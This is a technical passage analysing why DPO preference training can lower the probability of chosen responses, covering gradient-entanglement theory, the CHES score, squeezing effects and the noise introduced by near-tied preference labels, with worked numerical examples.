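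Suppose the chosen gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the rejected gradient is $(0.3, 1.5)$, so the cosine between them is only 0.20. The change is then $1 - 0.3 = +0.7$. If the chosen response becomes more likely and its gradient shrinks to $(0.1, 0)$ in the same direction, the change becomes $0.01 - 0.03 = -0.02$, and the probability of the chosen response falls.

That fall is tiny because, to first order, the chosen log-probability cannot change by more than $C\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_c - g_r\rVert$. A short chosen gradient therefore makes a fall more likely but also limits its size. The gradient tends to lengthen as the response loses probability. This allows larger falls but also raises the threshold for a fall, so the decline may stop.

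Only a positive inner product can exceed the threshold, even when the threshold is low. At the decisive digit of the tool call, where the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.02, the two gradients with respect to the token scores have an inner product of about −0.05. The product is negative, so this part of the update raises the probability of the 4. If the whole call loses probability, the cause must be in other tokens or in the layers that produce the scores.

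### What happens after the differing token

According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen responses lost probability on datasets whose pairs differed by only a few edits, and explains this in terms of the tokens that follow the difference. Yuan and colleagues make the same assumptions about the model's probabilities and calculate how they change at each position.

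The argument needs several things to be true:

- The two responses have the same length and differ in exactly one token, which is not the last.
- Training can move the token scores at each position freely, and a push on the scores at one position affects both responses alike, even though the text before that position differs by a token.
- After the difference, the model gives each token that actually follows at least as much probability in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and gives every alternative at most as much.

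Before the difference, nothing changes, because the two gradients cancel. At the difference, the log-probability of the chosen token changes by $1 - p_c + p_r$ per unit step, which is never negative. (The main text of the paper has the two probabilities swapped. The derivation in its appendix gives the version here.)

After the point where the two responses differ, they contain the same correct tokens, so DPO tries to raise each token's probability in the preferred response and lower it in the rejected one. Write $q_c$ and $q_r$ for the model's probability distributions over the next token in the preferred and rejected contexts. The net push on the scores is $q_r - q_c$, which by assumption is negative or zero for the correct token and positive or zero for every other token. DPO therefore lowers the scores of correct later tokens. The downward push is stronger because the model gives the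 correct token a lower probability in the rejected context, and less likely tokens have larger gradients.

The size of the effect depends on how unsure the model is. If there is only one alternative at a position, and the correct token has probability $a$ in the chosen context and $b$ in the rejected one, its log-probability in the chosen response changes by

$$-2(1-a)(a-b)$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, this comes to −0.16 (the same token in the rejected response loses 0.24). With $a = 0.999$ and $b = 0.99$, values closer to those expected for a closing bracket, this comes to −0.00002.

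In the tool call, the chosen digit gains $1 - 0.97 + 0.02 = 0.05$ and the brackets after it lose almost nothing, so on this account the correct call should become more likely. But the gain is small because the model was already confident, and a single later token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would outweigh it. If the model had given each digit a probability of 0.5, the gain would have been 1, and outweighing it would have taken seven such tokens. The argument therefore applies most strongly when a capable model easily gets the decisive token right but still has a lot of uncertain text to write, as in a mathematical solution where the rejected version contains one slip near the beginning.

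The weak assumption is that the two contexts share scores. If they used entirely separate parameters, the probabilities of the chosen response's later tokens would rise instead of falling, because lowering the rejected response's probabilities would not affect them. A real network is somewhere between these extremes. It presumably represents two contexts that differ by one token in much the same way, so much of the decrease should carry over to the chosen response.

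Real networks also share parameters between positions, which the argument leaves out. An update that changes the digit also changes weights that help produce the function name. The text before the digit is the same in both calls, so any change in its probability cancels out of the margin, and the pair's own gradient does not correct it. Yuan and colleagues find that, when only the output layer learns, a long shared opening makes the probabilities of both responses more likely to move in the same direction.

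In a test of this account, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen and rejected answers differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". When the answers ended on that word, the chosen one gained probability. When one more word followed, it lost some, and with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement" it lost more. The gradients of the differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words aligned closely, some with cosine similarities near 1.

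This fits the role given to later tokens, but in the runs with endings, the probabilities of the chosen answers fell even though the inner product never became large enough to satisfy the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition describes one pair, while a training run has many. Razin and colleagues prove, for single-token responses, that the probability of a chosen response falls further if it is also the rejected response to other prompts, provided that the model represents the prompts similarly. In a dataset where "positive" is right for some tweets and wrong for others, the same response is constantly chosen for some prompts and rejected for others. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of shared endings than for the exact condition.

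### When a single token is enough

Text after the point where the responses differ can't be the only cause. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each with a chosen and a rejected response of one token. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Across all their runs on this model and two smaller ones from 2024, the probability of the chosen token fell by at least 0.21. There were no later tokens or other training pairs to cause the drop, and the results were similar without SFT.

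Yuan and colleagues prove that for single-token responses, the inner product of the gradients is negative and the probability of the chosen response must rise. This is compatible with the finding by Razin and colleagues that the probability can fall, because the two results concern different parameters. The theorem holds the hidden embedding fixed and trains only the output layer, and Razin and colleagues prove that the probability cannot fall in that setting. Their own theory also lets the hidden embeddings change, treating each one as a set of numbers that training can adjust directly. This is a simplification, since the embeddings in a real network come from shared weights, but it still accounts for their changing during training.

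Let $h$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the response, $W_v$ the output vector of token $v$ (its "unembedding"), and $\bar W$ the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. With its terms collected, their formula makes the rate of change of the chosen token's log-probability proportional to

$$(1 - \pi_c + \pi_r)\,\lVert h\rVert^2 + \langle W_c - \bar W,\; W_c - W_r\rangle$$

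The term with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ comes from changes to the output vectors and is never negative. The inner product comes from movement of the hidden embedding, which DPO shifts in the direction $W_c - W_r$. That shift raises the score of every token whose output vector lines up with this direction. If other likely tokens line up with it better than the chosen token does, they gain probability and the chosen token loses it.

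Here is a case with three tokens, in which $h = (1.07, 0.90)$ and DPO shifts it along $W_c - W_r = (0, 2)$:

| Token | Output vector | Probability | Change in score from the shift in h | Total change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen | (4, 2) | 0.6 | +4 | −1.0 |
| rejected | (4, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | −8.9 |
| a third token | (0, 6) | 0.3 | +12 | +5.0 |

The last column also includes the effect of changes to the output vectors. The chosen and rejected tokens have the same first component, so subtracting one output vector from the other removes it. The remaining direction favours the third token three times as much as the chosen one. The more the two output vectors have in common, the less of the chosen token's own vector is left in the difference. Whether the resulting shift in probability is harmful depends on what the third token means.

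Both parts of the formula become small when the model is nearly certain of the chosen token, because $\bar W$ then almost coincides with $W_c$. But the token's probability can still fall over a whole run, as it did for "Yes" in the experiment with Llama 3 8B, which started at 0.99. A theory of the first step can predict a slow start but is of little use for predicting where training ends, and Razin and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis.

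### From hidden embeddings to the CHES score

For responses of many tokens, the same theory adds a term for every pair of positions. Each term is the inner product of two hidden embeddings multiplied by a coefficient. Terms that pair a position in the chosen response with one in the rejected response lower the chosen response's probability if the coefficient is positive, while terms that pair two positions within the chosen response raise it.

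Each coefficient is the inner product of the model's prediction-error vectors at two positions, and it lies between −2 and 2. The error vector at a position is the vector with a 1 for the token that actually occurs and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in their three models on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, so they set every coefficient to 1. The sums then reduce to the CHES score given earlier, $\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$.

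The score is the left side minus the right side of the condition of Yuan and colleagues, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no gradients. The score is meant for ranking pairs, and a positive value doesn't by itself predict a fall, because the full formula has other terms that push the chosen response's probability up.

Setting the coefficients to 1 also ignores how confident the model is in each token. When the model is almost sure of a token, the error vector is close to zero, and so is every coefficient that involves it. This may be true of nearly every position in a tool call. The CHES score counts those positions in full, so it may exaggerate the risk for predictable text.

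To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores, the highest, and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained three models on each group. The order of the groups by CHES matched their order by displacement perfectly. Chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost a lot in those with high scores. Ranking by edit distance, the measure that Pal and colleagues had proposed, showed no such pattern. Chosen responses gained probability on average in almost every group, and the few losses were small. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement no better. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

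CHES clearly did best on general chat data, but one reason for caution is that response length may explain part of its success. Almost all the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive (over 99% for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. The high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Such a response would also tend to have a longer gradient, which makes a fall easier under the inequality above. The comparison didn't include the difference in length as a separate predictor, so it is hard to tell how much of the score's success comes from length and how much from similarity. When Razin and colleagues used CHES to filter training data, they switched to a length-corrected version.

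The other reason is that pairs in open-ended chat data rarely share most of their wording. A test showing that edit distance predicts displacement poorly in such data doesn't show that it is irrelevant in a dataset made entirely of near-identical pairs. Razin and colleagues accept that Pal and colleagues demonstrated the effect in controlled settings. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) credits both papers with linking displacement to similarity computed from the model, which blurs the difference between them because edit distance depends only on the text.

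### Whether the rejected response dominates the update

Another explanation has nothing to do with similarity at first. It holds that the DPO loss is simply more sensitive to the rejected response. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, let $x_c$ and $x_r$ be the probabilities of the two responses divided by their probabilities under the reference model. The loss is then $-\log\big(x_c^\beta/(x_c^\beta + x_r^\beta)\big)$, and its derivatives satisfy

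$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_r}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_c}\right| = \frac{x_c}{x_r}$$

The ratio grows as training raises $x_c$ and lowers $x_r$. From this, Feng and colleagues conclude in a purely theoretical paper that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. *3D-Properties* makes the same argument with the raw probabilities, using the ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$.

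Several papers repeated the argument in 2025. *SGDPO* restates the ratio of Feng and colleagues. Lv, Sun and colleagues, in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, add that the two responses usually share many tokens, so the weak upward push on the chosen response cannot offset the strong downward push on the rejected one, and the probabilities of both fall. *InfoPO* extends the argument to the model's parameters, stating that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

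The derivatives are correct, but their ratio depends on which variables we differentiate with respect to. For the tool call at the start of training, the ratio is 48.5 in the *3D-Properties* version. It is 1 in Feng and colleagues' version, because each response still has the probability that the reference model gives it. With log-probabilities, the ratio is always 1. The model and the loss are the same in all three cases, so we cannot predict what training will do from the ratio alone.

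Training changes parameters, and to get there one needs the chain rule. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_r = \pi_r\, g_r$. The rejected response's share of the loss gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_r}\,\nabla_\theta \pi_r = \frac{\beta\sigma(-m)}{\pi_r}\cdot \pi_r\, g_r = \beta\sigma(-m)\, g_r$$

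The factor $1/\pi_r$ cancels because the quantity it multiplies shrinks at the same rate as $\pi_r$. No token's gradient with respect to the scores can therefore be longer than $\sqrt{2}$, however improbable the token. *InfoPO* keeps the reciprocal but does not account for this cancellation. Cho and colleagues likewise infer from the reciprocal that DPO makes unbounded updates.

One can compare the two ratios directly for a single differing token, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens:

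| Chosen probability | Rejected probability | Ratio of probabilities | Length of rejected gradient ÷ length of chosen gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 48.5 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.000005 | 100,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1.0 |

The two happen to be close in the tool call (the top row), which may be why the argument seems to describe strong models well. In the other rows they are barely related. The rejected gradient is much longer than the chosen one only when the chosen token is close to certain and its gradient has almost vanished. Making the rejected token a thousand times rarer has no visible effect.

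In a model with only two possible responses, one gains whatever probability the other loses, so their probabilities change at the same speed. The ratio of the derivatives could still be 48.5.

Which response falls "faster" also depends on whether we measure probability or its logarithm. If the chosen response goes from 0.60 to 0.50 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.05, the chosen response loses twice as much probability, but the rejected one loses more log probability, and the ratio between them rises from 6 to 10. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which works with raw probabilities, predicts that when the responses are similar, the chosen one may fall, and by more than the rejected one. This prediction and Feng and colleagues' finding that the rejected response falls faster can both be true of a run in which the margin grows.

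As the rejected probability approaches zero, the limit used in the ratio argument, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ also works against large updates. Suppose that training with $\beta = 0.1$ has pushed the rejected call from a probability of 0.02 down to one in a trillion while the chosen call has stayed where it was. The reciprocal $1/\pi_r$ has risen from 50 to a trillion, but the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.09, so this pair now moves the parameters less than it did at the start. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to take both probabilities to zero. One-step derivations show how both can start to fall, but not that they tend to zero.

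*3D-Properties* trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability at first and lost it later, while the derivative with respect to the rejected probability rose sharply. That rise follows from the derivative's formula and is not evidence of a large update. When Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment from different starting points, both probabilities collapsed once the rejected one had become very small, but the chosen responses lost only a little probability when the rejected one was moderate. The ratio argument predicts this pattern. But all four prompts shared the network's weights, so gradient entanglement could also have caused the collapse, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

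A log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above 0, so the chosen response may have little room to rise. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.4 requires the two log-ratios to move 4 apart. If the digit is the only uncertain token in the correct tool call, that call can contribute at most 0.03, and the rejected call has to fall by at least 3.97. By contrast, a chosen essay with a log-probability of −200 could supply all 4. For short or predictable outputs from a model that already does the task well, almost the whole margin must therefore come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability. Whenever the gradients of the two log-probabilities have a positive inner product, this lowers the chosen response's log-probability too.

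## Where the lost probability goes and when the fall does harm

When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, responses outside the pair gain it. These may be harmless rewordings of the chosen response or serious mistakes, and the margin is the same either way.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, showed that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output moves probability mainly to the most likely output. This squeezing effect, as they call it, comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's token scores into probabilities. Training that lowers one token's log-probability raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's score rises the most.

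Here is one such step, of size 1, on a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only about 0.04, yet A's probability rises by 0.11. The other 0.07 or so comes from B and C, which were not the target. When A is pushed down instead, all the other tokens gain probability.

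A short calculation gives the general rule. If $p_r$ is the probability of the target, another token $j$ gains, to first order, only if

$$p_j > \sum_k p_k^2 - p_r$$

With D as the target, the threshold is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385, and only A exceeds it. With A as the target, the threshold is negative. A peaked distribution has a large sum of squares, and a rare target subtracts little from it. Squeezing is therefore worst when a confident model learns to avoid an output it would rarely have written. Ren and Sutherland report both trends.

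But DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. At the decisive digit of the tool call, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token except 4 and 5, as shown earlier, so squeezing doesn't arise directly there. Squeezing needs rejected tokens that follow different text from the chosen ones. Ren and Sutherland expect it mostly with off-policy data, meaning responses that the model being trained did not write and to which it often assigns low probability.

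The 2026 paper *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* (title shortened) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect, which it traces to prediction errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. But the two terms are worth distinguishing, because squeezing raises the probability of the chosen response when that response is already the model's most probable output.

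### Measurements in language models

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, using Pythia models from 2023 and Qwen1.5 models from 2024, none larger than 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many texts, including rephrasings of both responses, answers to other questions and random sentences. None of these log-probabilities rose during DPO. Rephrasings of the chosen response fell faster than the chosen response itself, so the lost probability was not simply moving to other wordings of the same answer.

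At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland took the token with the highest probability under the model at that point in training. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This shows that the predictions became sharper, but the sum is not the log-probability of a response the model would write, because each token is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from the earlier top tokens.

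They also tested the explanation by running SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO, to make the rejected responses more likely. Squeezing weakened, as predicted. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found less benefit from that preparation. Their table below shows changes in log-probability, relative to the SFT model, for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters trained on dialogue data.

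| Method | Chosen response | Unrelated text | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | +8.86 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

Under plain DPO the model's favourite tokens gained 5.85, so here too the predictions sharpened while the chosen response fell. Gate-DPO, the remedy that Mouiche and Bahi propose, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

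$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected tokens' probabilities. At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.993 and training proceeds almost as usual. As $s$ approaches 0, the gate drops to 0.007 and the push on the rejected response nearly stops. Slower growth of the margin also keeps the weight on the chosen response from fading so soon.

Gate-DPO clearly changes the probabilities, but the evidence that it improves answers is weak. The "unrelated text" includes answers to other questions and scrambled words, which users don't need the model to produce. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. The paper also reports a fall under plain DPO of 4.84 in its sensitivity tests, compared with 11.90 elsewhere, and does not explain the difference, although it describes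 the training budget as the same.

The size of the fall varied widely between models. On the same dialogue data, the chosen response fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. These models also date from 2023 and 2024. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient stays large and noisy even when the loss is already small. If so, the choice of rejected responses would matter as much as the choice of model.

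### When the difference leads away from both responses

Probability can also go to an output that resembles neither response. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove this for a bag-of-words model, which ignores order and draws every token from the same distribution. Training on a pair raises each token's score in proportion to how much more often it occurs in the chosen response than in the rejected one. For responses of equal length, probability moves away from the chosen response and towards a string that repeats the token whose score rises most.

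In a simplified example, a tool call has ten tokens from a vocabulary of ten. The chosen call contains one 4, the rejected call has a 5 in its place, and the nine tokens they share include neither digit. Every token starts with a probability of 0.1. If training raises the score of 4 by 3 and lowers the score of 5 by 3, the margin is 0.6 at $\beta = 0.1$. The token 4 then has a probability of 0.71 at every position, and each shared token has 0.036. The chosen call becomes about 1,500 times less likely than before, while the probability of a string of ten 4s rises from one in ten billion to 3.4%.

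(The chosen call gains a little at first. What the theorem shows falling at every step is an upper bound on its probability.)

Fisch and colleagues conclude that chosen responses degrade faster when they are similar to the rejected ones. The bag-of-words model exaggerates this danger for tool calls, because a real language model can raise the probability of "4" at one position without raising it everywhere. The danger is still real to the extent that positions share parameters.

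The toy network in *3D-Properties* also moved probability to outputs that no training pair contained. For each prompt, it started with a probability of 0.12 on each of the eight responses used in the pairs and 0.02 on each of the other two. Late in training, those two gained what the chosen and rejected responses lost. The paper describes the lost probability as dispersing at random, which seems to contradict squeezing, but the experiment cannot distinguish scattering from concentration because only two of the ten responses can gain when the other eight fall together.

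### Refusals that turn into compliance

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their single-token experiments produced both:

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
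| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The largest fall in the table was harmless. It occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, and the lost probability went to variants of the chosen token. When the two tokens had similar meanings, much of the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. This fits the earlier point that subtracting one output vector from another removes whatever they share.

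The same thing happened with whole responses in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, two models from 2024 that already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. The team trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

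The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. No pair trained the models to prefer complying over refusing, yet after DPO the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts.

The reward model's choices don't explain the result, since breaking ties at random had a similar effect. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs with two refusals and pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, so training a model to prefer one refusal over another was enough to make it refuse less. When the team instead used human-labelled answers from a range of models, the chosen responses gained probability and refusal rates did not drop. Removing the most similar pairs or adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop.

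These pairs were near-tied and alike in meaning, but they were not near-identical strings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on a pair of tool calls that differ in one digit would do comparable damage. In that pair, the difference is what the model should learn.

### Why some fall is normal

In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that one should expect some fall in the chosen probability after SFT on the chosen responses. The reasoning, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it, links the average log-ratio to a KL divergence. If SFT has worked so well that the chosen responses look like samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

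$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

Any change to the model's distribution then lowers the average, even an improvement. Ren and Sutherland confirmed the 2024 paper's related observation that longer SFT before DPO makes the fall larger.

The 2026 summary's claim that DPO "inevitably" lowers the chosen probability is too strong. Chosen responses won a comparison, so they may be better than typical samples, or they may come from another source. In either case, their average log-ratio can rise. The identity also doesn't justify arbitrarily large falls, because a large average fall means that the model has moved far from its reference, as measured by KL divergence.

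Even the ideal RLHF solution can lower the probability of a chosen response. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and rewards of 1, 0 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the best model gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.03 and 0.88. If the preference pair consists of the first two answers, the chosen one should lose most of its probability because the third answer is better. But DPO trains only on that pair, so nothing in its loss ensures that the lost probability goes to the third answer.

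*3D-Properties* reports training two Baichuan2 models from 2023 on pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems. In one run, both solutions came from Baichuan2. In the others, the chosen solution came from the dataset, the rejected solution came from a weaker Qwen model, or both were true. The changes below are in average log-probability per token, and "full marks" means that GPT-4 judged both the answer and the working correct.

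| Source of chosen / rejected solution | Chosen, 13B | Full marks, 13B | Chosen, 33B | Full marks, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 6.0% | – | 25.7% |
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.050 | 7.9% | −0.003 | 29.9% |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | +0.051 | 4.8% | +0.158 | 29.2% |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | +0.068 | 4.3% | +0.002 | 28.2% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | 3.2% | +0.057 | 28.6% |

The only run in which the chosen solutions lost probability produced the best results for both models. For the 13B model, the more probability the chosen solutions gained, the lower the accuracy was. The chosen log-probability is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when comparing runs on different pairs. The table doesn't show that a fall helps, because the runs used different data and the differences between the 33B runs are close to what chance would produce on 2,000 test problems.

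### One right answer or many

Whether a fall matters depends largely on how many outputs are acceptable. Suppose only one string is a correct tool call and the model samples its output. Then the call's probability is the model's accuracy on that request, and a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the error rate. Displacement that is benign in meaning can still cause errors here, because a program that requires "Yes" may reject "yes". Displacement to a string that makes the same call, such as one with different spacing or argument order, does not add errors.

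If the model always writes its most likely token, a moderate fall in the correct token's probability does not change the output until another token overtakes it. Squeezing may even help in that setting if the most likely token is already correct, but it entrenches the mistake if that token is wrong.

By contrast, a chosen essay with a log-probability of −200 has about one chance in $10^{87}$ of appearing word for word, so making it seven times rarer has no practical effect. The total probability of all the good essays is what matters, and the chosen reward doesn't measure it. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success on general benchmarks as a sign that displacement is often benign in those settings.

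A fall in the chosen response's probability can do harm even when many outputs are acceptable. There are countless ways to refuse a request, yet the safety-trained models still moved towards complying. A fall can also be harmless when only one result is correct, since a mathematics problem has one answer but many valid solutions, and a model can move from the chosen solution to another that works. For open-ended tasks, sampling outputs during training and grading them is therefore the useful check. For a tool call with one correct form, the log-probability of the chosen response directly measures success, and a sustained fall is reason enough to stop training and inspect the model's outputs.

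## What changes when the starting model is already strong

The labels in many preference datasets are far less certain than the one on the tool call. Developers often sample both responses from the model they are about to train and ask a person or a judge model to pick the better one. The stronger the model, the closer its responses tend to be in quality. Eventually the difference is smaller than the judge's error, and the labels become nearly random.

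### A better model writes closer pairs

Suppose a model writes two tool calls for the same request and each is correct with probability $p$. The chance that exactly one is correct is $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% for a model that is right 70% of the time but under 6% for one that is right 97% of the time. Nearly all of the stronger model's other pairs contain two correct calls, and a judge that has to pick a winner will go by spacing or argument order, or choose at random.

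Meta saw a similar trend in open-ended answers while training its 2023 chat models. It collected human comparisons in batches, using responses from successively better versions of the models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators marked a growing share of the pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure". When it applied DPO to Llama 3, Meta used only pairs marked "better" or "significantly better" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

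Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured the trend over four rounds of DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to every prompt and scored them itself. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The score gap shrank ninefold when measured independently with GPT-4o-mini, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more alike. The team proves that the length of $d$, the difference between the two gradients, is at most a constant times the distance between the representations. The signal must therefore vanish if the representations converge and the constant stays bounded. Because the constant differs from pair to pair, the theorem can't be used to calculate how fast this happens.

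The responses converged in the experiment, but it isn't clear that the model's strength caused this. The self-trained model won only 19.69% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the convergence can't be explained by all its responses being excellent. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a loss of diversity after reinforcement learning. The model may also have become worse at picking out its best and worst responses, which would shrink the gap that GPT-4o-mini measured.

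### When the score gap is no larger than the judge's error

*Llama 2* also shows how judges cope with close pairs. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and checked how often each agreed with the annotators on its own test set:

| Annotators' rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
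| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The reward models may be better than the near-chance agreement in the bottom row suggests, because annotators are also unreliable on near-tied pairs. If an annotator and a reward model each identified the better response 65% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 55% of pairs.

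Newer judges did not do much better. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reward models and judge models matched human preferences between similar responses 57% to 65% of the time. But the range was only slightly higher on the benchmark's English prompts, at 59% to 66%, so similarity accounts for little of the error in that test.

A large measured score gap doesn't guarantee a reliable label. If seven responses are equally good and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 2.7 points on average. A filter that requires a gap of at least 2 points would keep most of these pairs, although their labels are random.

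### How much of the first update survives

The Bradley–Terry model gives the cost of such noise. Let $\Delta$ be the true reward gap between two responses, and let $d$ point towards the better one. The label is right with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. The weight starts at 1/2, so a right label moves the parameters along $+\tfrac{\beta}{2}d$ and a wrong one along $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}d$. The average is

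$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(-\Delta)\big]\,d$$

Noiseless labels would give $\tfrac{\beta}{2}d$, so the bracket is the share of the update that survives.

| True reward gap | Chance that the label is right | Share of the first update that survives | Pairs needed for a clear signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.10 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 63 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 3 |
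| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 1 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for the average signal to be twice its standard error, assuming that all the pairs train the model on the same difference. A reward gap ten times smaller requires over a hundred times as many pairs.

This loss of signal differs from the cancellation that shortens $d$ in near-identical pairs. When two unrelated essays are equally good, $d$ is long and each label produces a full-sized update, but almost half the updates go the wrong way. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise argues that near-tied pairs lower the signal-to-noise ratio and produce conflicting gradients.

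Adam makes up for only part of this loss. If a batch had 64 pairs that all differed in the same way, with a reward gap of 0.2, the earlier formula for Adam's average step implies that the step would be about 63% as long as with noiseless labels. Real batches mix many differences, each found in only a few pairs, so they lose more of the step length.

The calculation describes raters whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't apply to a program that runs both tool calls and checks the results, because that program will label the pair correctly every time, however similar the texts are.

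### Why one label counts as certain

If many people labelled the same pair, a share $\sigma(\Delta)$ of them would prefer the better response, and the average loss would be

$$-\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(m) - \sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m = \Delta$, so for a reward gap of 0.2, training should stop at a margin of 0.2. But most datasets contain only one label for each pair. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

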